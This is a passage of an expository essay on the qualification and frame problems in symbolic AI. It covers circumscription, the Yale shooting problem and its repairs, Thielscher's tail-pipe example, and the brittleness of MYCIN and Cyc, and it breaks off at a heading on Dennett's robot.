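The claim that no finite list of conditions covers an open world is central to the qualification problem, but McCarthy didn't prove it. He argued from examples in which someone lists the conditions for using a boat and a critic thinks of one that is missing. These examples show that the lists people have tried were incomplete and suggest that the next one will be too, but they don't show that every possible list must be. In 1980, McCarthy wrote only that fully stating the conditions seemed to need an "impractical and implausible number of qualifications".

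An easy way to write a finite list of conditions is to include only one, that nothing prevents the boat from crossing. McCarthy pointed out that, taken literally, this means a tool can be used unless it can't. He still thought the sentence was useful because it suggests making a plan to use the tool.

The designer could also try a more informative condition, such as "the boat stays afloat and someone can propel it to the other side". This covers the leak, the oars, the rowlocks, the exhaust stack and arguably the sea monster. But before a crossing, a program can't observe that the boat will stay afloat. It has to infer this from holes, loads, weather and so on, so the designer needs a list of everything that affects whether a boat floats. General concepts can make the list much shorter, but the program still has to connect them to things it can observe.

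The claim is therefore most plausible for conditions that a program can check in advance, in a world where nobody has stipulated everything that can happen. In Amarel's version of the puzzle, the list is complete because nothing can go wrong that the digits don't represent. Arguably, a complete list exists in principle even for a real river, since there may be only so many distinguishable ways to arrange a boat and its surroundings, but nobody could write it or check it before setting off. Explaining brittleness requires only the weaker claim that the lists people actually write leave out conditions that sometimes matter.

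### Replacing the list with a probability

Perhaps the program doesn't need a list. If 2 of the last 100 crossings failed, it could assign a 2 percent chance of failure to the next one without specifying what might go wrong. That 2 percent covers leaks, hawks and problems that nobody has thought of. It also helps with decisions. A ferry operator who knows the chance of failure can decide whether life jackets are worth buying, whereas circumscription concludes only that the boat will cross, which gives no reason to buy any.

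McCarthy discussed a version of this reply in which a bridge near the missionaries is merely improbable. One of his two arguments against it was that the whole situation, with its peculiar cannibals, has no probability, so the probability of a bridge given that situation is hard to take seriously. This argument isn't very convincing for real boats, which have track records, and people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief would reject it for the puzzle too.

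His other argument was that people settle on the normal interpretation, with no bridge and no sea monster, before they consider these possibilities. A reasoner has to get a set of possibilities from somewhere before it can assign probabilities to them. Defenders of the probabilistic reply can reserve some probability for a catch-all possibility, "something else goes wrong". This seems a good partial answer, but it leaves two questions open.

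One problem is that the failure rate depends on which crossings one counts: all crossings, those in rowing boats, or those in rowing boats on this river in March. Narrower groups resemble the next crossing more closely but contain fewer cases. Choosing a group requires some idea of what makes crossings fail.

The other is which facts should raise the number. Let F mean that the crossing fails, with P(F) = 0.02, and let E mean that the boat has a broken oar, which is true of one crossing in 200, so P(E) = 0.005. The chance of failure given a broken oar is:

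P(F | E) = P(F ∧ E) / P(E)

We can learn almost nothing about this from the 2 percent figure. If every crossing with a broken oar fails, P(F ∧ E) = 0.005 and P(F | E) = 1, and if none fails, both are 0. Either case is consistent with an overall failure rate of 2 percent. The same calculation applies to green hulls if one boat in 200 has one. A program given only the overall failure rate therefore has no basis for treating a broken oar as a greater risk than green paint. If the designer supplies a separate probability for each kind of fact, the designer is listing exceptions again. Many of these probabilities can be estimated from data, but for rare exceptions the program needs some general knowledge of what oars do.

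Even when a probability is given, using it takes further knowledge. In another of his variations, McCarthy gave a cannibal alone in the boat a 1 in 10 chance of stealing it and asked how likely a plan is to succeed. In the eleven-crossing solution above, a cannibal is alone in the boat three times. If each trip carries a separate risk, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. If instead each cannibal has a 1 in 10 chance of being a thief who steals whenever he is alone, the probability is 0.9² = 0.81, because two cannibals can share the three trips. McCarthy noticed the difference between these two kinds of risk, but he answered 0.9, which is correct only if a single chance event settles all three trips.

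### What defeats a default

Circumscription lets a program ignore what its facts don't mention, but it doesn't determine which facts, once added, should make the program revise its conclusions.

A later example shows both sides of this. McCarthy (2001) described a traveller who plans to fly from Glasgow to London and then to Moscow. To take a flight, the traveller must be at the departure city and have a ticket, and the flight must exist. With circumscription, a program can conclude that the plan works. If someone adds that the traveller loses the ticket in London, the program can no longer draw this conclusion, but it can show that the plan works if the traveller buys another ticket there. Nobody has to change any of the earlier sentences. (McCarthy called the note tentative, because he had heard that his version of the formalism was incorrect and hadn't yet fixed it.)

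The example works because McCarthy had listed having a ticket as a precondition. He noted that a traveller who flies without extra help must also be clothed and able to walk and speak English, but that it would be unreasonable to list all such conditions in a description of air travel. He considered grouping them under a single abnormality and assuming that it was absent, but this had two problems. First, someone still had to mention each condition and the program had to circumscribe it, just as the program with the boat had to circumscribe broken oars. Second, if one condition failed, such as when the traveller needed a wheelchair, the program could no longer assume that nothing was abnormal, even though the other conditions still held. McCarthy suggested possible repairs for both problems but didn't work them out.

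Doyle (1985), in *Circumscription and Implicit Definability*, explained why this part is hard. Many AI methods help a program ignore *impossibilities*, such as moves that can't lead to a solution, which is always safe. Ignoring *possibilities* is riskier because some will turn out to be real, so the program needs a reason to ignore some and not others. Doyle concluded that little was known about when and how to use circumscription. McCarthy had likewise accepted that a program would need domain-specific knowledge to decide what to circumscribe and when to take it back.

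A robot that can't foresee an obstacle may still be able to recover from it. Martin and Thielscher's *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX* presents a system that plans on the assumption that actions will succeed as they normally do. If an action unexpectedly fails, the system reasons about the assumptions it made and tries to recover. Listing every obstacle in advance is then less important, provided the robot can detect the failure and is still able to try something else. A robot that finds a rowlock missing before it leaves the bank can look for another boat, but it may be unable to recover if it discovers a leak in the middle of the river.

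## The Yale shooting problem: default reasoning that reaches the wrong conclusion

Circumscription seemed to offer a short solution to the frame problem. A designer could write one default, that facts persist unless something abnormal happens, and have the program minimise abnormality. Hanks and McDermott (1986) tried this on a three-event story in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* and found that the program couldn't work out how the story ended. Other researchers call the example the Yale shooting problem because Hanks and McDermott worked at Yale. Their paper won an award at that year's AAAI conference, and they published a revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, in 1987.

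### A gun, a wait and a shot

A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots him. The 1986 paper doesn't name the man, but later accounts usually call him Fred.

Let Holds(f, s) mean that fact f is true in situation s. Let Ab(f, a, s) mean that f is abnormal with respect to action a in s, because something about the action stops f from being true. In a slightly simplified notation, Hanks and McDermott's four axioms are:

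1. Holds(alive, S0)
2. Holds(loaded, result(load, s))
3. Holds(loaded, s) → Ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ ¬Holds(alive, result(shoot, s))
4. Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, result(a, s))

Fred is alive at the start, and loading a gun makes it loaded. Shooting Fred with a loaded gun kills him, which is an exception to his staying alive. The last axiom is the default that a true fact stays true unless there is an abnormality. No axiom mentions waiting, because nothing relevant happens during the wait.

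S1, S2 and S3 are the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. In ordinary logic, the program can deduce only that Fred is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1. It can't even deduce that Fred survives the loading, because it can't prove that nothing abnormal happened to him. Minimising Ab is supposed to fill these gaps.

Someone who reasons forward from S0 assumes at each step that things are normal. Fred survives the loading, the gun stays loaded during the wait, and the shot kills him. But one can also start at the end and work backward. Suppose that the shot is normal and Fred survives it. Then the gun can't have been loaded in S2. It was loaded in S1, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. Both stories satisfy all four axioms, and both are minimal models:

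| Situation | Fred dies | Fred lives |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | Fred is alive | Fred is alive |
| S1, after loading | Fred is alive, gun is loaded | Fred is alive, gun is loaded |
| S2, after waiting | Fred is alive, gun is loaded | Fred is alive, gun is not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | Fred is dead | Fred is alive |
| Only abnormality | The shot ends Fred's life | The wait unloads the gun |

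### Why minimising abnormality cannot choose

If the gun is still loaded after the wait, axiom 3 implies an abnormality in the shot. If it isn't, axiom 4 implies an abnormality in the wait. Every model of the axioms therefore contains at least one of these two abnormalities, and each model in the table contains exactly one. Circumscription ranks one model above another only if the first model's abnormalities are a proper subset of the second's. Neither of these sets contains the other, so circumscription ranks neither model above the other.

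Counting abnormalities instead would produce a tie here, and the wrong answer in a version of the story from Kautz's *The Logic of Persistence* (1986), where firing the gun also empties it. The intended story then contains two changes, the victim's death and the unloading of the gun. The other story contains only one, because the gun empties during the wait and the shot changes nothing. A program that chose the story with fewer changes would conclude that the victim survived.

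Hanks and McDermott count something as a conclusion only if it is true in every minimal model. By this standard, the program concludes only that Fred is alive until the shot and then either alive or dead, which is true but useless. Raymond Reiter, who developed one of the main default logics, instead saw default reasoning as selecting one coherent set of beliefs and reasoning within it until new information arrives. A program that worked this way could select the story in which Fred lives and plan further on that basis. Hanks and McDermott objected that there was no general procedure for isolating one such set.

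Some conflicts between defaults should leave a program undecided. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, and that Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. The two defaults conflict, and it is hard to see how a logic could choose between them from these facts alone. The shooting story differs because it has only one default, which conflicts with itself when the program applies it to different facts at different times, and because people have no doubt about the answer.

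Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped invent, so the failure did not depend on circumscription. The outcomes also appeared when they replaced the situation calculus with another way of representing time.

This very small program is brittle. It gets the right answer if the shooter fires immediately after loading, because axiom 2 guarantees that the gun is loaded at the moment of the shot, but adding a pause in which nothing happens breaks it. The designer could add a sentence stating that waiting doesn't unload guns, but that would be a frame axiom, which the default was meant to replace. The program's facts are acceptable and its default is reasonable, but together they allow a sequence of events that no person would take seriously. Unlike the program that had no information about rowlocks, this one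 isn't missing an obstacle.

### Preferring later changes

In the story people expect, the abnormality comes later. Yoav Shoham therefore proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, and Kautz built a similar preference into a version of circumscription. Under Kautz's rule, one model is better than another if they contain the same changes up to some moment, and at that moment the better model has only some of the other's changes. The two shooting stories first differ during the wait, when the gun becomes unloaded in one and nothing changes in the other. Under the rule, the second story is better, so the victim dies.

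Kautz also supplied a counterexample to his own rule. He leaves his car in the parking lot in the morning and later learns that it is gone. The rule postpones changes as long as possible, so it implies that the car disappeared just before he learned of it. But someone could have stolen it five minutes after he parked. A program that used this rule would conclude, without any evidence, that the car was still there at lunchtime. IBM (2005) included this problem under the name "StolenCar" in a set of examples for automated reasoning.

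The rule works for the gun because causes come before effects. Whether the gun is loaded affects whether Fred dies, so it helps to settle the gun's state first. When a program reasons backward from an observation to its cause, as with the missing car, time order alone is little help. Kautz concluded that a proper treatment of persistence needed "a richer theory of causation".

Even when reasoning forward, a program needs to know how long facts usually last. Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. In his *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), a response to an earlier report on the problem, McCarthy considered the related case of night, which normally persists until dawn. His intuition was that the default itself should include definite knowledge of this kind,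 rather than say that all phenomena persist and treat dawn as an abnormality.

Hanks and McDermott also objected to such repairs more broadly. Circumscription was appealing because one simple rule, the same for every subject, would produce the right conclusions. If a designer has to work out which conclusions are right and then find an ordering that produces them, the ordering is the real theory of reasoning and the logic adds little. They thought circumscription axioms usually ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations". Their objection seems right about the original ambition, though stating an ordering formally still has some use. Kautz, for example, thought that stating defaults as preferences between models made it easier to notice when a proposed solution was inadequate.

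### Minimising causes, or doing without the default

Another repair minimises causes instead of changes. The designer writes two causal laws, that loading a gun causes it to be loaded and that shooting someone with a loaded gun causes death. The designer also adds a rule that nothing changes unless an action causes it to. The program then assumes there are no causal laws beyond those it needs.

This works because the program can no longer avoid one abnormality by assuming another. In the original version, assuming that the gun became unloaded removed the need for an abnormal shot. Here, the law that loaded guns kill still holds when the gun is empty, so assuming that waiting unloads guns adds a third law without removing either of the others. The smallest set of laws is the original two, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies.

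In exchange, the designer has to state what causes what, including indirect effects. Suppose Fred is walking when the gun goes off. If the only listed effect of the shot is his death, nothing causes him to stop walking, and the rule about causes implies that he keeps walking. The designer needs another law stating that death stops a person from walking.

The conclusion can also depend on how the designer writes the laws. Motivated Action Theory, developed by Lynn Stein and Leora Morgenstern, assumes that events occur only if something has caused, or "motivated", them. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, objects that the theory can yield the desired conclusion from one description but not from another that is logically equivalent.

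The last main repair removes the default and compiles persistence into the axioms, using the successor state axioms that Reiter derived. For the shooting story, two are enough:

Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload)

Alive(result(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

Waiting is neither loading nor unloading, so the gun is still loaded in S2 and Fred is dead in S3. The program derives both results by ordinary deduction, so it doesn't compare models.

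As with the telephone call, this works only if the description of the world is complete. Schubert's subtitle limits his version of the method to "worlds with fully specified actions". In Kautz's car example, the description is incomplete. If the program is given only the facts that Kautz parked and then worked at his desk, its axioms prove that the car is still in the lot. His report that the car is gone contradicts that conclusion, and the program has no way to infer a theft. Kautz's own rule gave a bad estimate of when the car disappeared, but it could accommodate the report without contradiction.

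### The potato that failed to go in

Default reasoning can fail in the same way on the qualification problem. Suppose a program assumes by default that nothing prevents an action, and somebody plans to put a potato in a car's tail pipe and then start the engine. One would expect the potato to go in and the engine not to start. Thielscher showed that if the program assumes as few obstacles as possible overall, it also finds a second possibility, in which the person cannot insert the potato, perhaps because it is too heavy, so the pipe stays clear and the engine starts.

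Each story contains one blocked action, and neither set of obstacles contains the other, so minimisation rules out neither story. Thielscher calls models like the second story *anomalous* and credits Vladimir Lifschitz with discovering the difficulty in 1987.

An action can cause this trouble even if nobody intends to perform it. In a later paper by Thielscher, a robot with some glue could either move a block or glue it to the table. The situation calculus describes what would follow from each possible action, including the gluing. If the gluing works, the block becomes abnormal because the robot can't move it. A program can avoid that abnormality by assuming that something was wrong from the start. For example, if the block was already immovable, the robot could neither glue it nor move it. This assumption also gives a minimal model, so the program can't conclude that the robot can do either,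 and Thielscher calls the robot "paralyzed".

His remedy is to treat "this action is blocked" as a fluent, like the position of a block. The program assumes that every such fluent is false at the start. After that, a fluent changes only if something causes it to change, and otherwise it persists. The tail pipe example then works as follows:

1. At the start, the pipe is clear, the potato is not too heavy and neither action is blocked.
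2. Nothing blocks the insertion, so the potato goes into the pipe.
3. A potato in the pipe causes the pipe to be clogged.
4. A clogged pipe causes starting the engine to be blocked.

The program compares models only by their abnormalities in the *initial* situation. The expected model has none, because the blocked engine is a result of the first action. The anomalous model has two, since the potato is too heavy and the insertion is blocked from the start. The program selects the expected model because its empty set of abnormalities is a subset of the other model's set.

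The same machinery can be used to explain an unexpected failure. Suppose the program has a list of four things that stop a car from starting: a clogged pipe, an empty tank, a low battery and engine trouble. If the car fails to start although the pipe is clear and there is petrol in the tank, the program concludes that the battery is low or the engine has a problem. If it has ruled out all four, then as a last resort it records what Thielscher calls a miraculous disqualification, a failure that it can't explain, so it doesn't have to reject the observation that the car didn't start.

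Thielscher also used the tail pipe to argue against preferring later changes. In an example he credits to Erik Sandewall, a car is parked in a neighbourhood where a "tail pipe marauder" is known to put potatoes in tail pipes. After a while there may or may not be a potato in the pipe. Shoham's method assumes there is no obstacle unless the program can prove there is one, so it predicts that the car will start. Thielscher's method allows both possibilities and makes no prediction. This seems the better response, although a driver would also want to know how likely a potato is.

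Thielscher did not claim to have solved the computational side of the problem. To justify assuming that nothing blocks an action, a standard reasoning program must check that the assumption is consistent with what it knows, so it has to consider and rule out every obstacle on its list. He suggested that a solution might need a parallel architecture that ignores an obstacle until some piece of information points to it.

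### Obstacles from general laws

Ginsberg and Smith (1988), in *Reasoning About Action II*, tried to derive the obstacles to an action from general laws instead of listing them. For example, the law that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust implies that a car with a blocked exhaust can't start. Their program first works out the result of an action while ignoring such laws, then checks whether the result violates any of them. If it does, the program treats the action as impossible.

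This handles some cases that are awkward to list. For example, the rule that a robot can't move a block to an occupied place fails when a bar connects blocks A and B. The robot can then move A to where B is now, because B moves out of the way, unless a third block stands where B would have to go. A designer who lists obstacles needs a more complicated rule for each arrangement, whereas the law that two things can't be in the same place covers all of them.

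But a general law doesn't determine whether an action will fail or change something else. The law about exhausts is consistent with a car that won't start, and also with one that starts and blows the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith remarked that a potato in an exhaust nozzle of the space shuttle surely wouldn't prevent a launch. Similarly, a powerful robot arm might knock aside a block that would stop a weaker arm. Ginsberg and Smith therefore asked the designer to state, for each action, which laws can block it. Thielscher's causal rules require the same kind of judgement, since someone has to decide whether the potato clogs the pipe or the engine clears it.

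Kartha (2001), in *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem*, combined solutions to the frame and qualification problems within circumscription. Thielscher had used classical logic for persistence and defaults only for obstacles, so that the two could not interfere. Kartha used nested abnormality theories, which divide a description into blocks, each with its own abnormalities to minimise. Separating the minimisations can prevent a program from reducing one kind of abnormality by increasing another.

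The extra structure makes reasoning take more computation. Cadoli and colleagues (2001) proved in *Complexity of Nested Circumscription and Abnormality Theories* that reasoning with these theories is PSPACE-complete in general, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. They attributed some of the difficulty to the nesting itself, though they also identified easier cases.

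The repairs that handle the gun and the potato succeed because they add causal knowledge, or use time order as a substitute for it. A default of the form "assume that things are normal" doesn't determine which of two abnormal stories is more believable. Someone has to tell the program that loaded guns kill and that potatoes clog pipes, and an open world contains many more such facts to write down. Patrick Hayes had encouraged researchers to express most of common sense in logic, and McDermott had enthusiastically supported the project. McDermott (1987) reported "with special pain" that his conclusions about its progress and prospects were now mostly negative.

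## MYCIN and Cyc: missing common sense as the cause of brittle expert systems

While logicians looked for a formal treatment of defaults, other researchers built expert systems without one. An expert system is a program that encodes a specialist's knowledge of a narrow domain, often as a few hundred if-then rules. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford began in 1972, advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and later on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. It did well in a careful trial, but McCarthy later described a case in which a patient who got only the treatment it recommended would probably die.

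### How MYCIN reached its advice

Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, translates several of MYCIN's rules into English. RULE037, slightly shortened, has four conditions and a conclusion:

- If the identity of the organism is not certain,
- and it is gram-negative (a standard stain divides most bacteria into two groups),
- and it is shaped like a rod,
- and it is aerobic, meaning that it grows in oxygen,
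- then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.

MYCIN worked backward from its goals. To find an organism's class, it collected the rules whose conclusions were about class and checked whether each rule's conditions held, either by applying other rules or by asking the physician. Additional rules chose the drugs. The program had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

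The 0.8 in RULE037 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that measures how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. For evidence e in favour of a hypothesis h, it is roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

CF = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

If an organism has a 50 percent chance of belonging to the family and the four conditions raise that to 90 percent, the factor is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. MYCIN's builders did not treat these numbers as real probabilities. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of their book on the project, admits that their attempt to justify the factors theoretically "was flawed", and that the numbers mixed the strength of the evidence with the importance of acting on it. Precision mattered little in practice, since the experts needed only four or five grades of strength.

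Like the overall failure rate for boats, the 0.8 allows for exceptions without naming them, but it doesn't help the program recognise one.

### Ten cases of meningitis

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with physicians. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of viral, fungal, tuberculous and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs based on the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

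Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer program. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most specialists accepted the prescription, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
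|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty members, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, but the best faculty member was only two ratings behind. With ten cases, this is good evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists but weak evidence that it was better. Its three unpopular prescriptions weren't strange. Each was for penicillin alone, while at least half of the specialists preferred a combination of two drugs.

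The trial was also a closed world. Someone had already established that every patient had infectious meningitis, and a person had picked out what seemed to matter from each patient's records. The specialists rated only the choice of antimicrobial drugs, so MYCIN could not lose marks for overlooking anything else a patient needed. These limits were fair, since choosing these drugs was MYCIN's job, but they meant the trial could not show what would happen if a case needed something more.

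### A patient with cholera

McCarthy (1984) gave such a case in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. If a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy presumed that this would kill the bacteria, but thought the patient would most likely die long before then. In the full text of the lecture, McCarthy (1983) explained that the damaged intestines lose fluid while the antibiotic is working, which is likely to be fatal.

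The treatment works only if the patient survives long enough, and MYCIN did not represent this precondition. It couldn't have done so without new vocabulary, because its variables ranged over things such as bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, and it had no concept of illness or death. It also didn't predict what a treatment would do, so a physician could not ask it what harm might result from giving a patient penicillin.

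MYCIN gave no sign that the user was arguably misusing it by applying a program for blood infections and meningitis to cholera, an intestinal disease. It did better with bacteria missing from its vocabulary. Scientists came to understand the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and McCarthy found that the program answered "unrecognized response" when a user entered a new bacterium. But it could not detect an unfamiliar situation described entirely in words the program recognized.

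McCarthy blamed such failures on the lack of common sense. He wrote that nearly all expert systems lacked some knowledge and abilities that every ordinary person has, and "This lack makes them 'brittle'." He meant that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for and that "they usually don't recognize their own limitations". A system that doesn't recognize its limitations gives no warning, so it fails abruptly.

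It is debatable whether MYCIN's mistake about cholera was a failure of common sense. The fact that cholera kills through fluid loss is medical knowledge, and a physician could have added a rule recommending fluids. Common sense supplies the more general knowledge that treatment takes time, that other things happen in the meantime, and that a dead patient can't recover. This knowledge would give a program grounds to check, for any disease, what else might happen during treatment, but the program would still need medical facts to work out the answer. McCarthy considered it a major unsolved problem to find a convenient formalism for what people know about events that happen at the same time.

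### The conditions that people supplied

MYCIN worked as well as it did because people handled the conditions its rules left out. The physicians who contributed the rules had already considered what the treatments would do to patients. The physician using the program was expected to know that a cholera patient also needs treatment for diarrhoea. McCarthy wrote that MYCIN did reasonably well "provided the user has common sense and understands the program's limitations".

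MYCIN's builders agreed, and they list a "closed world", meaning a vocabulary that covers the problem and is still reasonably small, among the features of a problem suited to this kind of program. They also write that the program relied on a cooperative and knowledgeable user, and that they knew of no safeguard against malice or ignorance. McCarthy tested this by entering that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a foetus, and MYCIN accepted the entry.

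MYCIN's builders had written a rule that male patients are not pregnant, because without it the program could ask pointless questions before it took account of the patient's sex. The rule settled whether a male patient was pregnant, but it didn't make the program check where a sample came from. Someone would have had to think separately of the connection between amniotic fluid and pregnancy, just as someone had to tell the program with the boat that a missing rowlock matters.

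Other conditions disappeared when experts turned their knowledge into rules. Suppose an expert knows that A leads to A1, A1 leads to A2, and A2 leads to B. If nobody routinely measures A1 or A2, the expert may write only:

A → B

The builders call this compiled knowledge. It gives the right answer as long as every link in the chain holds. If something prevents A1 from leading to A2 in a particular patient, a program that stores the whole chain has a place to record the exception, while one that stores only A → B has none and still concludes B. The builders noticed the missing reasoning when they tried to teach with MYCIN's rules, because students had trouble remembering rules without the reasons behind them.

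McCarthy made a related objection to if-then rules in general. People who know that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain why they heard nothing. A rule stores the fact as part of one procedure, so a program that can use the fact for one purpose can't necessarily use it for another.

### Cyc and the "unless" conditions

In *CYC: Using Common Sense Knowledge to Overcome Brittleness and Knowledge Acquisition Bottlenecks*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's passage on brittleness and proposed writing down the missing common sense by hand, in a single knowledge base that other programs could draw on. They also described large software in general as brittle "when confronted by problems that were not foreseen by its builders".

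The main example in the Cyc paper is a clear case of the qualification problem, though neither that paper nor McCarthy's lecture uses the term. An expert gives a medical program the rule that if a patient answers yes when a doctor asks "Do you have x?", then the patient has x. The rule seems fine until a patient lies, for example about a family history of insanity. The expert can add "unless the patient might lie about x", but then has to list the things people lie about and update the list as social attitudes change.

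Lenat and colleagues thought the rule looked sensible only because human readers already know what doctors, patients and interviews are. To the program, "asked in interview" is just the name of a function that returns yes, no or unknown. With Cyc, the exceptions would follow from general knowledge:

1. Cyc asks the expert what "asked in interview" means, and the expert classifies it as a kind of querying.
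2. Cyc already has a description of querying, which involves communicating and remembering.
3. These activities have constraints. When people communicate, the listener has to understand the message and the speaker has to want to convey it. When they remember something, the memory has to be accurate.
4. Cyc negates each constraint and offers the results as "unless" conditions.

This produces six conditions. For example, the patient may have misunderstood the question, may not want to tell the truth, or may remember wrongly. Nobody had to think of these possibilities specifically for medical interviews, and the same knowledge about communication would apply to a witness in court or a customer on the telephone. Ginsberg and Smith's program similarly used general laws to find obstacles to moving blocks.

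Lenat and colleagues did not claim that the six conditions were complete. The patient might be deaf and the doctor might take silence for "I don't know", or there might be noise in the room. One can always describe an action in more detail and find more ways for it to fail, and they believed that no description of a complicated real-world action could be complete. They expected the additional conditions to become less and less likely, so Cyc could be useful without a complete list, provided that it covered the common exceptions first.

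### How much is there to write down?

Cyc began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Texas. Lenat (1995) recalled that he and Mary Shepherd started work "knowing we had little chance of success", but saw no alternative.

Lenat and colleagues used a one-volume desk encyclopedia as their guide, though they were mostly interested in what it left out. An article on coke, the fuel, does not mention that burning fuel uses it up, or that nobody would make coke from coal unless the coke was worth more. For each article, the team would write down both the stated facts and the background knowledge a reader needs. A small group would do this for about 400 articles of different types. A larger staff of 10 to 50 people would then add the rest of the roughly 30,000 articles, mostly by copying and editing existing entries. The team estimated that the work would take about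 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day.

A knowledge base as large as Cyc's inevitably contains conflicting statements. For example, "People can't fly unaided" is true in ordinary life but false in a Superman comic. Cyc's developers later divided its statements into contexts, which they call microtheories, so that statements in different contexts can contradict each other. Within a context, most statements are defaults that exceptions can override.

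The plan depended on new articles needing fewer new common-sense entries as the work went on, a prediction that bears on whether the list of conditions is endless. In late 1985, an average new article required dozens of these entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after the first few thousand articles, this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles, so even 30,000 more articles would require only 3,000 more entries. They wrote that if the number didn't fall, they would have learned something interesting about common sense.

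Judging by later figures, there seems to have been more to write down than they expected. Gryz reports that as many as 30 people entered data at the same time, and that after six years the database held over a million assertions, toward a goal of around 100 million. A Cognitive World article defending the project puts Cyc's knowledge at 15 million items, most of them general statements such as "If you own something, you own all its parts". Cyc's planners had expected about 5,000 general concepts by the end of the first 400 articles. One concept can appear in many statements, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, millions of general statements are hard to reconcile with a list that was supposed to be nearly complete after a few thousand articles.

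### Did Cyc make programs less brittle?

Lenat and colleagues proposed testing Cyc by connecting it to expert systems and other programs and measuring how much their performance improved. This is a better test than the size of the database, which doesn't show whether the idea worked. But they weakened the test in advance by suggesting that if performance didn't improve, Cyc might not be big enough yet. Someone who accepts that explanation can keep adding knowledge indefinitely without having to conclude that the approach has failed.

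Gryz calls the results "rather unimpressive" for the resources involved, and he quotes a 2001 description of Cyc as one of the most controversial projects in the history of artificial intelligence. He also objects that a database of facts is useless without a mechanism for applying them to real problems. This is only partly fair to the original design, which included methods of reasoning in the knowledge base. But the objection identifies a difficulty that adding entries can't remove. In the medical interview, Cyc has to find the constraints on communication among everything else in its knowledge base, quickly enough that the doctor doesn't lose patience.

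Cyc's defenders reply that the number of facts is the wrong measure. The Cognitive World article contrasts Cyc's 15 million items with the 70 billion that Google claimed for its search bar, and argues that knowing many facts is at best a limited substitute for understanding. That is a reasonable answer to the objection that Cyc is too small, but it doesn't address Gryz's complaint about results. A trial like MYCIN's would be more persuasive, with specialists rating the same expert system with and without Cyc on cases its designers had not foreseen.

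*Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper from the Cyc side, restates the original explanation. It describes a program with many handcrafted rules about skin diseases that is useless outside its domain, and concludes that the brittleness of expert systems is "mainly due to a lack of common sense". It gives "Inanimate objects don't get diseases" as an example of the knowledge such programs lack. Adding that sentence would prevent one kind of absurd diagnosis. Preventing the next kind depends on how well the sentences already in the database cover cases their writers didn't foresee, and the disappointing results give some reason to doubt that they cover them well.

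### Why nobody used MYCIN

Missing common sense explains MYCIN's advice on cholera and its acceptance of the amniotic fluid, but it was probably not the main reason MYCIN was never used in hospitals. Its builders intended to test it on the wards but never did. They stopped work on its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978, before they published the successful trial.

MYCIN's developers mostly described problems of inconvenience. A consultation usually involved 50 or 60 questions, the number grew as they added knowledge, and few physicians wanted to type that many answers. Physicians also had to enter information they knew was stored on other computers in the same building. They could not volunteer an important fact and had to wait for the program to ask for it. Most would rather have telephoned a specialist. Perfect common sense would not have solved most of these problems if physicians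 still had to type answers to the same questions.

Maintenance was another obstacle. Some of the experts McCarthy consulted thought MYCIN would be fit to sell if someone could keep it up to date with new tests, diagnoses and antibiotics. Common sense can't replace this specialist knowledge. The experts who supplied it also disagreed, and the builders had no tool for reconciling those who used different concepts. Their best solution was to put one person, a knowledge base "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

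Some experts told McCarthy that MYCIN was not close to usable except for experiments, because it couldn't detect its own limitations. McCarthy was less sure. He thought its usability depended partly on whether doctors could be trusted to understand the documentation, and he suspected programmers of underestimating their users. When someone asked whether a program like MYCIN needed common sense of its own, he said it was not clear.

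The MYCIN group later experimented with a version of ONCOCIN, their cancer-treatment program, in which the physician proposes a plan first and the program interrupts only if it rates that plan significantly worse than its own. Planning first makes the physician less likely to forget to replace a patient's fluids when a program recommends only an antibiotic.

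## Dennett's robot and the bomb: deciding what is relevant

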